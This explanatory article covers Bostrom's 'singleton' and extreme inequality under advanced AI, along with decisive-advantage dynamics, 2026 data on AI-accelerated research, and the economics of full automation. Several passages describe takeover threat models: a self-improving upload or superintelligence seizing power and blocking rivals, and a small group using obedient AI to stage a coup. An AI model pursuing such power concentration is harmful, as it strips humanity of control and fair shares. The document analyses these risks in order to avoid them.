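# Extreme inequality as a long-run outcome to avoid, and how a singleton could change who gets what

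## Bostrom's warning about extreme inequality, and what a singleton is

A singleton is a world order in which a single agency makes the decisions at the highest level and no rival can threaten it. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who wrote widely on the long-term future of humanity, introduced the term in the early 2000s. It is part of a discussion about what happens to wealth and power when technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), becomes far more capable. A singleton could share the resulting wealth widely or leave nearly everything to whoever was in charge.

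Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, a short note published in a philosophy journal in 2006, listed four problems that a good singleton could solve and that a world of many independent powers perhaps could not. The first was arms races, which are costly even without a war and, with future weapons, could end in extinction. The second was a race to colonise space that would burn up the resources at stake. The third was extreme inequality, and the fourth was the danger that evolution among future beings leads somewhere terrible.

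Bostrom illustrated this with a scenario in which a single state, elite group or individual gains a decisive technological advantage, then uses it to harm the rest of humanity or take enormous amounts of resources. The advantage might come from superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, or from advanced molecular nanotechnology, which would build things with atomic precision.

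Extreme inequality is a little different from problems like arms races. An arms race can leave every party worse off, so every party has a reason to want it stopped. Under extreme inequality, the winner has no selfish reason to want a different outcome. It becomes a problem that all the parties share only if they consider it early, while none of them knows who will be ahead.

After the example, Bostrom added in brackets that the privileged individual or group might itself form a singleton, whereas one set up *ex ante*, before anyone knows who has won the lead, could have brought about "a more equitable distribution" of the gains. A singleton can therefore prevent extreme inequality or be the form it takes, depending on who sets it up and when.

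Bostrom wrote only that an earlier singleton *could* have shared better, not that it would. He also did not explain how states that distrust one another would come to create it. A world dictatorship that formed before any breakthrough would also be an *ex ante* singleton, and it might share nothing.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note presented as work in progress, raises the same worry about the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do almost all human work. The project would decide whose instructions its systems follow. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate everyone else. It would then be a world government in effect, and it would choose whether to hand power back. The note suggests that a group of democratic countries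 run the project under temporary rules and that other countries receive major benefits, which is close to Bostrom's *ex ante* singleton. All of this depends on a very fast and concentrated burst of progress, which Forethought thinks can't be ruled out.

### What makes a world order a singleton

Bostrom took the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. He uses it for a world order with a single agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy. It can also effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

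The second power matters for inequality because taxes move income and wealth from some people to others, and whoever allocates territory decides who gets land and, if civilisation spreads beyond Earth, who gets the resources there. An agency with only the first power would be safe from rivals but couldn't change who has what.

A singleton has to be supreme only among the powers within its reach, so the universe could contain many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation could reach it. In a multipolar world, by contrast, several independent powers are at the top and none can control the rest.

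Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a friendly superintelligent machine so powerful that nobody could threaten it or thwart its plans. Another is a "transcending upload", a human mind copied onto a computer and then enhanced until it is superintelligent. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, had already described how badly this last case could go. One upload improves itself in a runaway process while everybody else stays at a roughly human level, and it then stops others from doing the same. The future comes to reflect the preferences of one egoist, and power is distributed about as unequally as it can be. The paper also describes a small group gaining a similar position by controlling the first superintelligence and choosing its goals.

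Other examples of a singleton have no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values, those values and the people who held them would together count as an agency in Bostrom's broad sense. A moral code could also be a singleton if everyone adopted it and it prescribed enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole of world society. A code that tells its followers to favour other followers may spread that far, because once enough agents have adopted it and can check on one another well enough, those still outside have a selfish reason to join. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) adds a stable alliance of leading powers as another example.

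A singleton could leave people to run their own lives. It may contain many kinds of independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their elected representatives may decide what it does. If the singleton were a superintelligent machine, it could be almost undetectable from day to day and only enforce a few background conditions, such as security.

World government is a narrower idea than a singleton. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi adapts the sociologist Max Weber's definition of the state and defines a world government as a body with a monopoly on legitimate force across all of human civilisation. A moral code that nobody commands would not qualify. Assadi treats strong coordination among separate states as a separate category, but admits that the line is fuzzy, since it is unclear whether the United States was one state or many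 under the Articles of Confederation, between 1781 and 1789. Bostrom's term can cover both world government and strong coordination among states, because all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, whoever holds the weapons.

Because the term is so broad, the claim that a singleton could prevent extreme inequality means only that some possible singletons could. Others would impose it, and Bostrom warned that when a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation does too.

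### Whether one will form

The "singleton hypothesis" is Bostrom's name for the claim that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He called this an open question in 2002 and again in 2005, when he added that he thought the hypothesis was more likely true than not but gave no specific probability.

His first reason was that people have organised themselves on ever larger scales, from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to international bodies, and extrapolating that trend leads to a single unit. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI could help a singleton form, although Bostrom noted that cryptography might make strongly centralised ones harder to form. Support for a singleton could also grow after a catastrophe, as support for the League of Nations and the United Nations did after the two world wars.

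The historical argument is the weakest of these. Assadi traces a similar trend in biology, from single cells to complex organisms and then to animals that live in groups, but also notes that no single state has ever ruled the whole world. Even a world government that lasted a million years would rule for only a tiny part of the time that Earth can still support life. A trend towards fewer and larger units is also compatible with a world that settles at two or three. Bostrom had cautioned against judging the question by passing trends in international affairs, since new technology may change the basic conditions of politics. That is fair, but the same possibility makes the older record a less certain guide too.

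Bostrom's remaining reason for expecting a singleton, which does not depend on a trend, is that an agency with a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology could use it to keep others from catching up, particularly in the technologies that mattered for its own security. In that case, extreme inequality of power would come first and lead to the singleton.

### Which inequality, and what is wrong with it

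Bostrom did not define extreme inequality in the 2005 note. The term can cover any distribution in which one person, group or state holds most of the world's wealth or most of its power, which are different things. Even extreme inequality of wealth alone needs a careful definition.

Wealth is what people own at a given moment, and income is what they receive over a period. In a hypothetical community of ten people, each person earns 20 a year from work. One of them also owns all the robots, which are worth 1,000 and bring in another 100 a year. Nobody else owns anything. Later the robots improve, and the owner's income rises from 120 to 3,240 while everyone else's doubles to 40.

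| | The owner | Each of the other nine | Owner's share of the total | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth at the start | 1,000 | 0 | 100% | 0.90 |
| Yearly income at the start | 120 | 20 | 40% | 0.30 |
| Yearly income later | 3,240 | 40 | 90% | 0.80 |

The Gini coefficient condenses a distribution into one number, from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything. To calculate it, economists line people up from poorest to richest and plot the share of the total that the bottom tenth, the bottom fifth and so on hold between them. If B is the area under that curve, the coefficient is 1 − 2B. Where there are just two groups, with equality inside each, the formula reduces to the richer group's share of the total minus its share of the population. The owner is a tenth of the community and receives 40% of its income at the start, which gives 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30.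 (With only ten people the measure cannot go above 0.90. The ceiling approaches 1 as the population grows.)

Between the second row and the third, the nine workers' income doubles, but their share of all income falls from 60% to 10%. Whether that is a gain or a loss for them depends on whether absolute or relative income matters, and the Gini coefficient measures only the relative change.

Bostrom later used the Gini coefficient himself in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), which proposed that companies developing AGI should be open to investors from around the world. He put the coefficient for global wealth at about 0.89 and estimated that for share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. An AGI project nationalised by the United States would score about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake, because 4.2% of the world's population would hold all of it. He concluded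 that open investment looks less unequal than nationalisation. The comparison assumes that ownership of the AGI companies would resemble share ownership in general, but it could be more concentrated if a few founders had large holdings. The coefficient also differs little between extremely unequal distributions. A project belonging to a single person would score almost exactly 1, only 0.04 above one that belongs equally to more than 300 million people.

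Bostrom applied these figures to both financial gains and influence, but his own proposal shows that the two can be distributed very differently. He imagined shares with equal claims on profit, some carrying one vote each and others 1,000. If ten shares in every thousand carried 1,000 votes, their holders would receive 1% of the profits and cast about 91% of the votes. The 2005 example is ambiguous in the same way, because it involves both taking enormous resources, which brings wealth, and forming a singleton, which brings supreme power. A supreme agency that controls taxation can undo anyone else's fortune.

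Bostrom was also indefinite about why extreme inequality would be bad. Harming the rest of humanity is wrong on almost any view, however wealth is distributed. But taking vast resources that nobody yet owned might leave everyone else as well off as before, so an objection to that would need another basis, perhaps fairness, which his phrase about a more equitable distribution suggests. Yet in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) had put little weight on exactly how benefits were divided. He argued that if a superintelligence could bestow vast enough benefits, it would matter more that everybody got a significant share than how the shares compared, since even a tiny share would guarantee a very long and very good life.

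Extreme inequality might also be bad because it wastes resources. In his 2004 paper, Bostrom distinguished two ways in which beings who care about things like love, play and art might lose out to more single-minded competitors. They might lose their resources and die out, or they might survive without declining in number while their share of the world's wealth kept shrinking. He called the second outcome a disaster too, because the competitors would use up resources that could have served more meaningful purposes. On that reasoning, a lopsided distribution is bad because of how the dominant party uses its share, and nothing would be lost if a party with better aims held the same share.

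## How one developer or state could pull decisively ahead

In Bostrom's example, somebody already has a decisive technological advantage, but getting one would take several steps. A company or state first takes the lead in AI. It then uses its AI for AI research, so its AI improves faster than its rivals' AI. It uses the better AI to gain economic or military strength, and uses that strength to keep everyone else from catching up. It would then have the decisive strategic advantage that Bostrom described in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

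Any of these steps could fail. Competitors can copy published methods, steal secrets or train their own models on the output of the leader's models. AI that does research still needs computing power to run experiments, and good ideas may get harder to find. Economic strength depends on factories and suppliers, many of them in other countries. Rivals with powerful weapons may also act to stop the leader before it overtakes them.

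How quickly this could happen depends most on the second step, in which AI speeds up its own development. In *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group post about Bostrom's book, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage pointed out that many of Bostrom's proposals assume AI will be easy to improve once it reaches a certain level. If building it is instead "a long and incremental slog", rivals have years to respond.

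### What a lag is worth

If capability doubles n times a year and a rival is L years behind, the leader is 2^(nL) times as capable as the rival. A six-month lag makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable (2^0.5) if capability doubles once a year, and 32 times as capable (2^5) if it doubles ten times a year.

| Lag | One doubling a year | Four doublings a year | Ten doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
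| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 3 months | 1.2 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 4 | 32 |
| 12 months | 2 | 16 | 1,024 |

At ten doublings a year, a rival would have to be no more than about 18 days behind the leader to stay within a factor of 1.4 of it. Espionage might keep a rival that close, but building a chip factory or negotiating a treaty takes longer.

The formula assumes that both sides improve at the same rate. If only the leader has AI good enough to speed up research, the lag grows. A leader that moves twice as fast as its rival for a year makes progress that will take the rival two years, so a six-month lag becomes eighteen months.

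Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. It measures the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind. The task length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months, so their tasks were 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long. Open-weight models were improving faster, with their task length doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months, although trends this short often change.

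A 1.74-fold lead in task length doesn't translate directly into wealth or military power. Even a 32-fold lead might be of little use to a country short of factories, but a much smaller lead could be decisive if it let a country disable a rival's weapons.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country that leads in AI might be able to become dominant through economic growth alone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asked whether the leading country could grow until everyone else's economy was tiny by comparison. He called the piece speculative and set aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leading country.

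Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, and countries that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. Davidson thinks this could change once AI and robots can do all kinds of work. A country could then spend its output on making more of these workers, which would produce more output, and its growth rate would keep rising. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

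The model behind the argument is Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant that links size to growth. In this model, a bigger economy grows faster. Suppose two countries start with 60% and 40% of world output, and the larger one initially grows at 10% a year. Its share rises to 67% after five years, 86% after nine years, and 98% about five weeks before the ten-year mark. At ten years the equation gives infinite output, which is impossible, so it can describe only a period of growth before physical limits slow it.

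That calculation leaves out trade. Countries that trade with one another grow more like a single economy, so the relevant size is that of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it went alone, the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks AI could raise the United States' share to about 70%, by analogy with Britain, whose share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The analogy is loose, since a share of 25% can't rise eightfold. But the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

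No country makes everything it needs, however. Making advanced chips takes many specialised steps in different countries, and if America stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and could threaten to stop trading to get a better deal. This argument holds only if the break hurts everyone about equally. A leader that relied on one irreplaceable foreign supplier might lose far more than its rivals.

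The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that rivals can copy the leader. Followers can adopt discoveries that the leader had to make, as Japan and China did during their rapid growth in the twentieth century. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that performance improved as the model used more computing power on each answer, and the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also buy a robot and take it apart to learn how it works.

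If the United States led in AI, its companies would help the technology spread because they would want to sell it. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so these companies would earn the most by having their AI work with them. For example, workers in Germany might learn from American AI how to build better robots in their existing factories, and those robots would then be in Germany. The American government could ban such sales, but a ban would cost American companies a lot of money and might lose them business to Chinese competitors.

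Secrets could become easier to keep later. If AI systems did nearly all of the research, fewer people would know anything worth stealing, and rivals would find fewer employees to recruit as spies.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The most likely version is a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends existing limits on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. Members of the bloc might worry that some of them would then outgrow the rest. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could overcome this fear, and that a single country wouldn't have the problem because its government could stop part of the economy from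 breaking away.

A leading country could also take resources that nobody owns yet, especially in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If each country claimed space resources in proportion to its economy, relative shares would not change. Claiming space resources would therefore widen a lead only if being slightly ahead let one country take nearly everything.

Davidson considers it unlikely, but surprisingly plausible, that a single company could do the same. It would need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital, such as factories and robots, than everyone else combined. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of capital, the rest of the world has about $400 trillion, and competitors will catch up in nine months. Nine doublings would take the company to $512 trillion, so its capital would have to double every month. Davidson had estimated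 that capital would double about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate, the same growth would take nine years. Davidson later added that a rapid burst of AI progress might make much faster doubling possible. The calculation assumes that the rest of the world's capital doesn't grow, which makes the company's task look easier than it would be.

### Coups and rivals' threats

A country could pull far ahead of the others while power inside it remained widely spread, but a small group could change that by seizing control of the state. Coups normally depend on many people going along with them, and obedient AI systems could reduce that dependence by doing the work of government and much of the economy. Davidson expects such a group to have unprecedented control over the country. The group could then block sales that would spread the technology abroad, which would make it easier for the country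 to outgrow the rest of the world.

Foreign rivals would probably try to stop a developer or state from pulling decisively ahead. Bostrom warned in 2005 that creating a singleton by force could bring losses and risks where opponents have significant powers, and that trying to prevent one could sometimes do so too. A country with nuclear weapons might threaten to use them while the threat still worked, and even a leader with 90% of world output would still be vulnerable to them. This danger could lead it to share its technology, or to move faster and more secretly.

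### Concentration and permutation

A decisive lead could make the world more unequal, and it could also change who is at the top. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) calls these effects concentration, in which wealth or influence becomes more unequally distributed, and permutation, in which people's future positions depend less on their present ones. If three countries hold 70%, 20% and 10% of the world's wealth, a change to 95%, 4% and 1% is pure concentration. A change to 10%, 70% and 20% is pure permutation and leaves the Gini coefficient unchanged.

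The paper describes four ways superintelligence could cause such changes. It could replace workers, so that more income goes to owners of capital, which might happen even if no developer got far ahead. It could give the first developer a large enough advantage to determine the whole future. Automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without support from the public or wider elites, and so keep more of the country's output for itself. These three would mainly cause concentration. Permutation would come more from the fourth, rapid and unpredictable technological change, as some people made lucky bets and others' skills and investments lost their value.

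Bostrom and colleagues claimed only that extreme versions of both effects were more likely during a transition to superintelligence than in ordinary times, not that either effect was likely. Investors can partly protect themselves by owning a little of everything, but many private companies don't sell shares to the public, and prices may rise before investors can react. Someone who bets everything on the right technology can still overtake even the best-diversified fortune. The strongest military power can be overtaken in a similar way.

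If the United States government won a decisive lead, power would become more concentrated, but the same country would be at the top. A start-up's victory would also concentrate power, but it would bring permutation too, meaning a change in who is at the top. As Bostrom and colleagues remark, people who favour redistribution for unselfish reasons usually want less inequality, and would not be satisfied if a few of the poor swapped places with the rich.

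### How far apart developers were in late 2026

In 2026, the best open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, were only a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months using a different index.

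On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the leading company when its weights came out, compared with 95 for its predecessor, Kimi K3, and 130 for DeepSeek-R1. This is evidence that technology was still spreading quickly. The leading company's closest competitor, whether open or closed, could be no further behind on the index than Kimi was. But a shorter lag in days can still be a bigger gap in capability if progress has sped up. A three-month lag is a 1.2-fold gap if capability doubles once a year, and a 5.7-fold gap if it doubles ten times a year.

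The measured lag also depends on the test. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers may tune their models to tests they can see, which would make followers look closer than they are. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* raises the possibility that closed developers could also pull away by continually training on feedback from their users, which rivals can't copy from a published paper.

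The evidence that AI was speeding up its own development was stronger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities on well-specified tasks were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. It's therefore unclear how much Anthropic was pulling away from its competitors and how much the whole field was speeding up.

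In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much more research labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Capability depends on how much computing power a company uses for training and how efficiently its algorithms use it. If computing power keeps growing at the usual rate, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that these matter about equally, so with a fixed amount of computing power, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Making discoveries two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times the labour, rising to perhaps ten times as the easy discoveries run out. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about twelve.

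If this acceleration compounds, Cotra's simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. One reason for doubt is that Cotra assumes discoveries grow only with the square root of labour, so ten times the labour yields about three times the discoveries. If experiments are a tighter bottleneck than Cotra assumed, the gain would be even smaller. Staff estimates may also overstate the effect, since a researcher who works twelve times faster may spend much of the time saved waiting for results.

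Google DeepMind has given different accounts of how much AI contributes to the company's AI progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that, as of October, the company had seen no significant speed-up. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), which covers the interview, adds that AI wrote over 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, so money may explain some of the faster releases.

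Anthropic was already withholding information that might help its competitors. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove details that "could accelerate other AI developers". This secrecy falls far short of a decisive strategic advantage, since competitors could still train and sell their own models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also publicly called on the industry to slow down during METR's assessment, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But Raschka's comparison covers only publicly available models, so a company's large private lead wouldn't appear there until it released the model.

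## How full automation could concentrate income and wealth

Extreme wealth inequality could also arise without anyone seizing power or gaining a decisive lead. If machines did nearly all the work that people do now, nearly all income would go to the machines' owners. The owners could use their earnings to buy more machines, while everyone else would have little to invest.

Full automation would concentrate income and wealth only if capital earned most of the world's income and a small group of people kept owning most of the capital. Economists and other writers on AI have challenged both assumptions.

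### What determines the capital share

Capital means everything used in production apart from labour, such as factories, computers and software. The capital share is the part of total income that goes to its owners and not to workers. Economists often study it with this formula:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to capital, and r depends on how easily capital can replace labour. If capital and labour each earn what one more unit of them would add to output, the capital share is:

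aK^r / [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]

The usual measure of how easily capital replaces labour is the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r). An elasticity of 2 means that if wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital, firms use about 2% more capital per worker. Accumulating capital raises the capital share when the elasticity is above 1 (capital and labour are then gross substitutes) and lowers it when the elasticity is below 1 (they are then gross complements).

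Suppose a is 1/3 and capital per worker starts at 1, so the capital share is 33%. Capital per worker then rises a hundredfold, while technology and the number of workers stay the same.

| Elasticity | Capital share afterwards | Output, compared with the start | Total income from capital | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.5 times | 0.02 times | 2.2 times |
| 1 | 33% | 4.6 times | 4.6 times | 4.6 times |
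| 2 | 83% | 16 times | 40 times | 4 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and K^r falls to 0.01, so capital's share of income falls close to zero. The owners have a hundred times as much capital as before, but their total income from it falls by 98%. With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5 and K^r rises to 10, which raises capital's share to 83%. Wages still quadruple, although labour's share of income falls from 67% to 17%.

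### Piketty's argument and an automated future

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in his 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that inequality tends to keep growing unless governments redistribute heavily or a shock such as a major war destroys large fortunes. Rich people save a larger share of their income and earn higher returns, so their wealth grows faster than other people's.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay published in December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued that Piketty was wrong about the past but would probably be right about a future with advanced AI and robots. They accept that the rich save more and earn more on their investments. But they think capital and labour have been gross complements, so when the rich accumulated capital faster, the extra capital lowered returns and raised wages.

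They compare this to a desert where a few people own all the oases. Each owner can earn more by digging another one. But if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls so far that the owners together earn less than before, and the people who use the water benefit.

Evidence suggests that capital has not easily replaced labour in the past. The capital share in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40% for centuries, even though the amount of capital has grown enormously. If capital could easily replace labour, the share should have kept rising. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies also found that capital was not highly substitutable for labour, at least in the United States.

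Inventors have also mostly looked for ways to save labour, which suggests that scarce labour held production back. In an economy with a hundred workers and a thousand robots that could each do a worker's job, making the robots 1% more efficient would be worth ten times as much as doing the same for the workers, so inventors would concentrate on the robots. If machines had been able to replace workers in this way, growth would probably have accelerated, because machines could have multiplied without more workers. Growth in the leading economies has instead been fairly steady.

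Piketty's evidence that capital easily substitutes for labour came from mid-twentieth-century Britain and France, where capital was scarcer relative to output and its share of income dipped. If capital and labour were gross complements, scarcer capital should have earned a larger share. Trammell and Patel reply that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time, and that the pattern reverses after excluding housing and properly accounting for depreciation and prices. The US capital share has risen recently, to as much as 44% in nonfarm business, but one rise doesn't show that capital has become a gross substitute for labour.

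Under full automation, adding machines would no longer require adding workers. Trammell and Patel use the term for a world in which capital is abundant and machines could produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work, and wages might even be very high. But robots would stay useful as their number grew, and the share of income going to their owners would approach 100%.

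### Who owns the capital

If nearly all income came from capital, incomes would be about as unequal as the ownership of capital. Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient in the United States at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If everyone held the same mix of assets, full automation would raise the income coefficient to around 0.75. The highest income coefficient recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

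In practice, people hold different assets. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in real estate, mostly their own homes. An ordinary house doesn't help make computers, robots or energy, and Trammell and Patel doubt that the very rich of the future would want to buy it. The land under the house may be worth little on its own, since the price of a median American house, about $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

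Company shares are likely to gain more from automation, and far fewer people own them. The wealthiest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, the next 9% own 39%, the next 40% own 6%, and the bottom half own 1%. If households within each group owned equal amounts, the Gini coefficient would be 0.90. Ownership is also very unequal within the top 1%, so the true figure is probably well over 0.9.

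These figures measure the starting point and would stay roughly constant if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return and had no sudden losses. Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality might then settle at a coefficient of about 0.95. They expect it to go higher because saving rates and returns will probably differ.

### How small differences in growth add up

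Rich people have historically saved more than poor people, but the argument doesn't depend on this continuing. If nearly all income comes from investments, anyone who keeps saving more than others will eventually be among the richest, whatever their reason for saving.

Richer investors can earn higher returns because good investing has fixed costs. Research that costs $1 million takes 10% of a $10 million fortune but only 0.01% of a $10 billion one. Piketty found that larger American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. AI might narrow the gap by making good financial advice cheap. Trammell and Patel think the gap is unlikely to disappear, and that the poor are even less likely to ever earn higher returns than the rich.

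Suppose two fortunes both earn 30% a year. One owner reinvests everything, and the other spends a thirtieth of the return, so the second fortune grows at 29%. The ratio of the first fortune to the second grows by a factor of 1.30/1.29 each year and doubles in about 90 years. If the first fortune starts with 1% of their combined wealth, it will have half after about 595 years.

Physical limits would stop both fortunes from growing long before the faster one caught up. In 595 years at 29%, the slower fortune would grow by a factor of more than 10^65, while the Earth contains only about 10^50 atoms. But if the slower fortune grew at 20%, the faster one would go from 1% to half of their combined wealth in about 57 years, during which the slower one would grow about 35,000-fold. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how large the gap in growth rates is and how long rapid growth lasts.

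How much risk investors take also matters. Suppose a player wins a bet 60% of the time, gaining as much as they stake. If they stake 20% of their money each time, it typically grows by about 2% a round. Staking half gives a higher average result, because a few players win enormously, but a typical fortune shrinks by about 3% a round. The Kelly rule gives the stake with the fastest typical growth, which is 20% for this bet.

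Trammell and Patel argue that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who invest roughly according to the Kelly rule will almost certainly own nearly everything in the very long run. Those who invest too cautiously fall behind, and those who take too much risk usually go bust.

Fortunes can also be lost, which limits how unequal wealth becomes. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2021), in *Uneven Growth*, built this into a model of automation. Each household saves until a random shock wipes out its assets and leaves it with only its wages. Everyone earns the same return in the basic version, and the distribution of wealth eventually settles down. The return that households earn in the long run is:

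return = discount rate + p × s × c

The discount rate measures how impatient households are, p is the yearly chance of losing a fortune, s is the dislike of letting spending vary over time, and c is the capital share after depreciation. Multiplying p, s and c gives the amount they add to the return. If p is 4% and s is 2, a capital share of 20% adds 1.6 percentage points, and a share of 80% adds 6.4. Automation raises the capital share and therefore the return, so households that don't lose their fortunes get rich faster.

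In that basic model, a standard measure of inequality at the top equals capital's share of income after depreciation. When the measure is 0.2, the average household in the top 0.1% has 1.6 times as much as the average household in the top 1%. At 0.7, it has five times as much. If the capital share approached 100%, the average household in the top 0.1% would have nearly ten times as much, so the top 0.1% would own almost everything the top 1% owned.

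The basic model gives about 0.2 for the United States, far below the roughly 0.7 in the data for wealth. A version that adds risky investments fits better. In that version, the automation of routine jobs since 1980 raised the measure for income from 0.54 to 0.65, about three-quarters of the estimated increase. This supports the idea that automation can raise inequality through returns on wealth, although households at the top of the same model still lose their fortunes and new ones replace them. Trammell and Patel expect fewer such losses if AI makes the world more stable or lets people control the wealth they leave to their descendants.

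### Private companies and Anthropic's listing

Small investors may miss the fastest growth if it happens while companies are still private. Privately held firms owned 8% of corporate capital in the United States in 2000 and 19% by the time Trammell and Patel wrote. They attribute the increase mostly to the growing importance of technology and other assets that outsiders find hard to value. A large investor can afford to study a company's secret technology, but a small investor can't, and the company may not want to publish the details.

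A company usually sells shares to the public to reach a larger pool of money. If a few people came to own nearly all wealth, companies could raise the money they needed from those few and would have little reason to seek other investors.

In November 2026, Anthropic became the first major AI lab to sell shares to the public, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Much of a company's growth can happen before ordinary investors can buy its shares. By June, Anthropic was worth $965 billion while still private, according to Fortune (2026). It then sold shares at $83 each, which valued it at $1.5 trillion.

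According to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026), Anthropic employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, about 1/28 of the offer price. Each founder had a fortune of more than $20 billion after the first day's trading. The venture capital firm Sound Ventures had invested $435 million, and its stake was worth about $7 billion, roughly 16 times as much. Investors who got shares at the offer price made 17% on the first day, while anyone who bought at the opening price of $111.50 was down about 13% by the close.

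The public also got only a small part of the company. Anthropic offered 980 million shares for about $81 billion, or about 5% of its value (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*). In October, it was considering reserving up to 20% of the offering, or about 1% of the company, for individual investors (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail*).

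The listing is weaker evidence that AI companies will stay private. Anthropic had signed deals requiring it to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure over the coming years, and Ortutay describes the offering as a way to raise money without more debt. SpaceX had raised about $75 billion by listing in June. Companies that need this much money may eventually have to go public, at least while the public still has substantial savings. Some small investors could also own a little of an AI company before it listed, through funds that held shares in its corporate backers.

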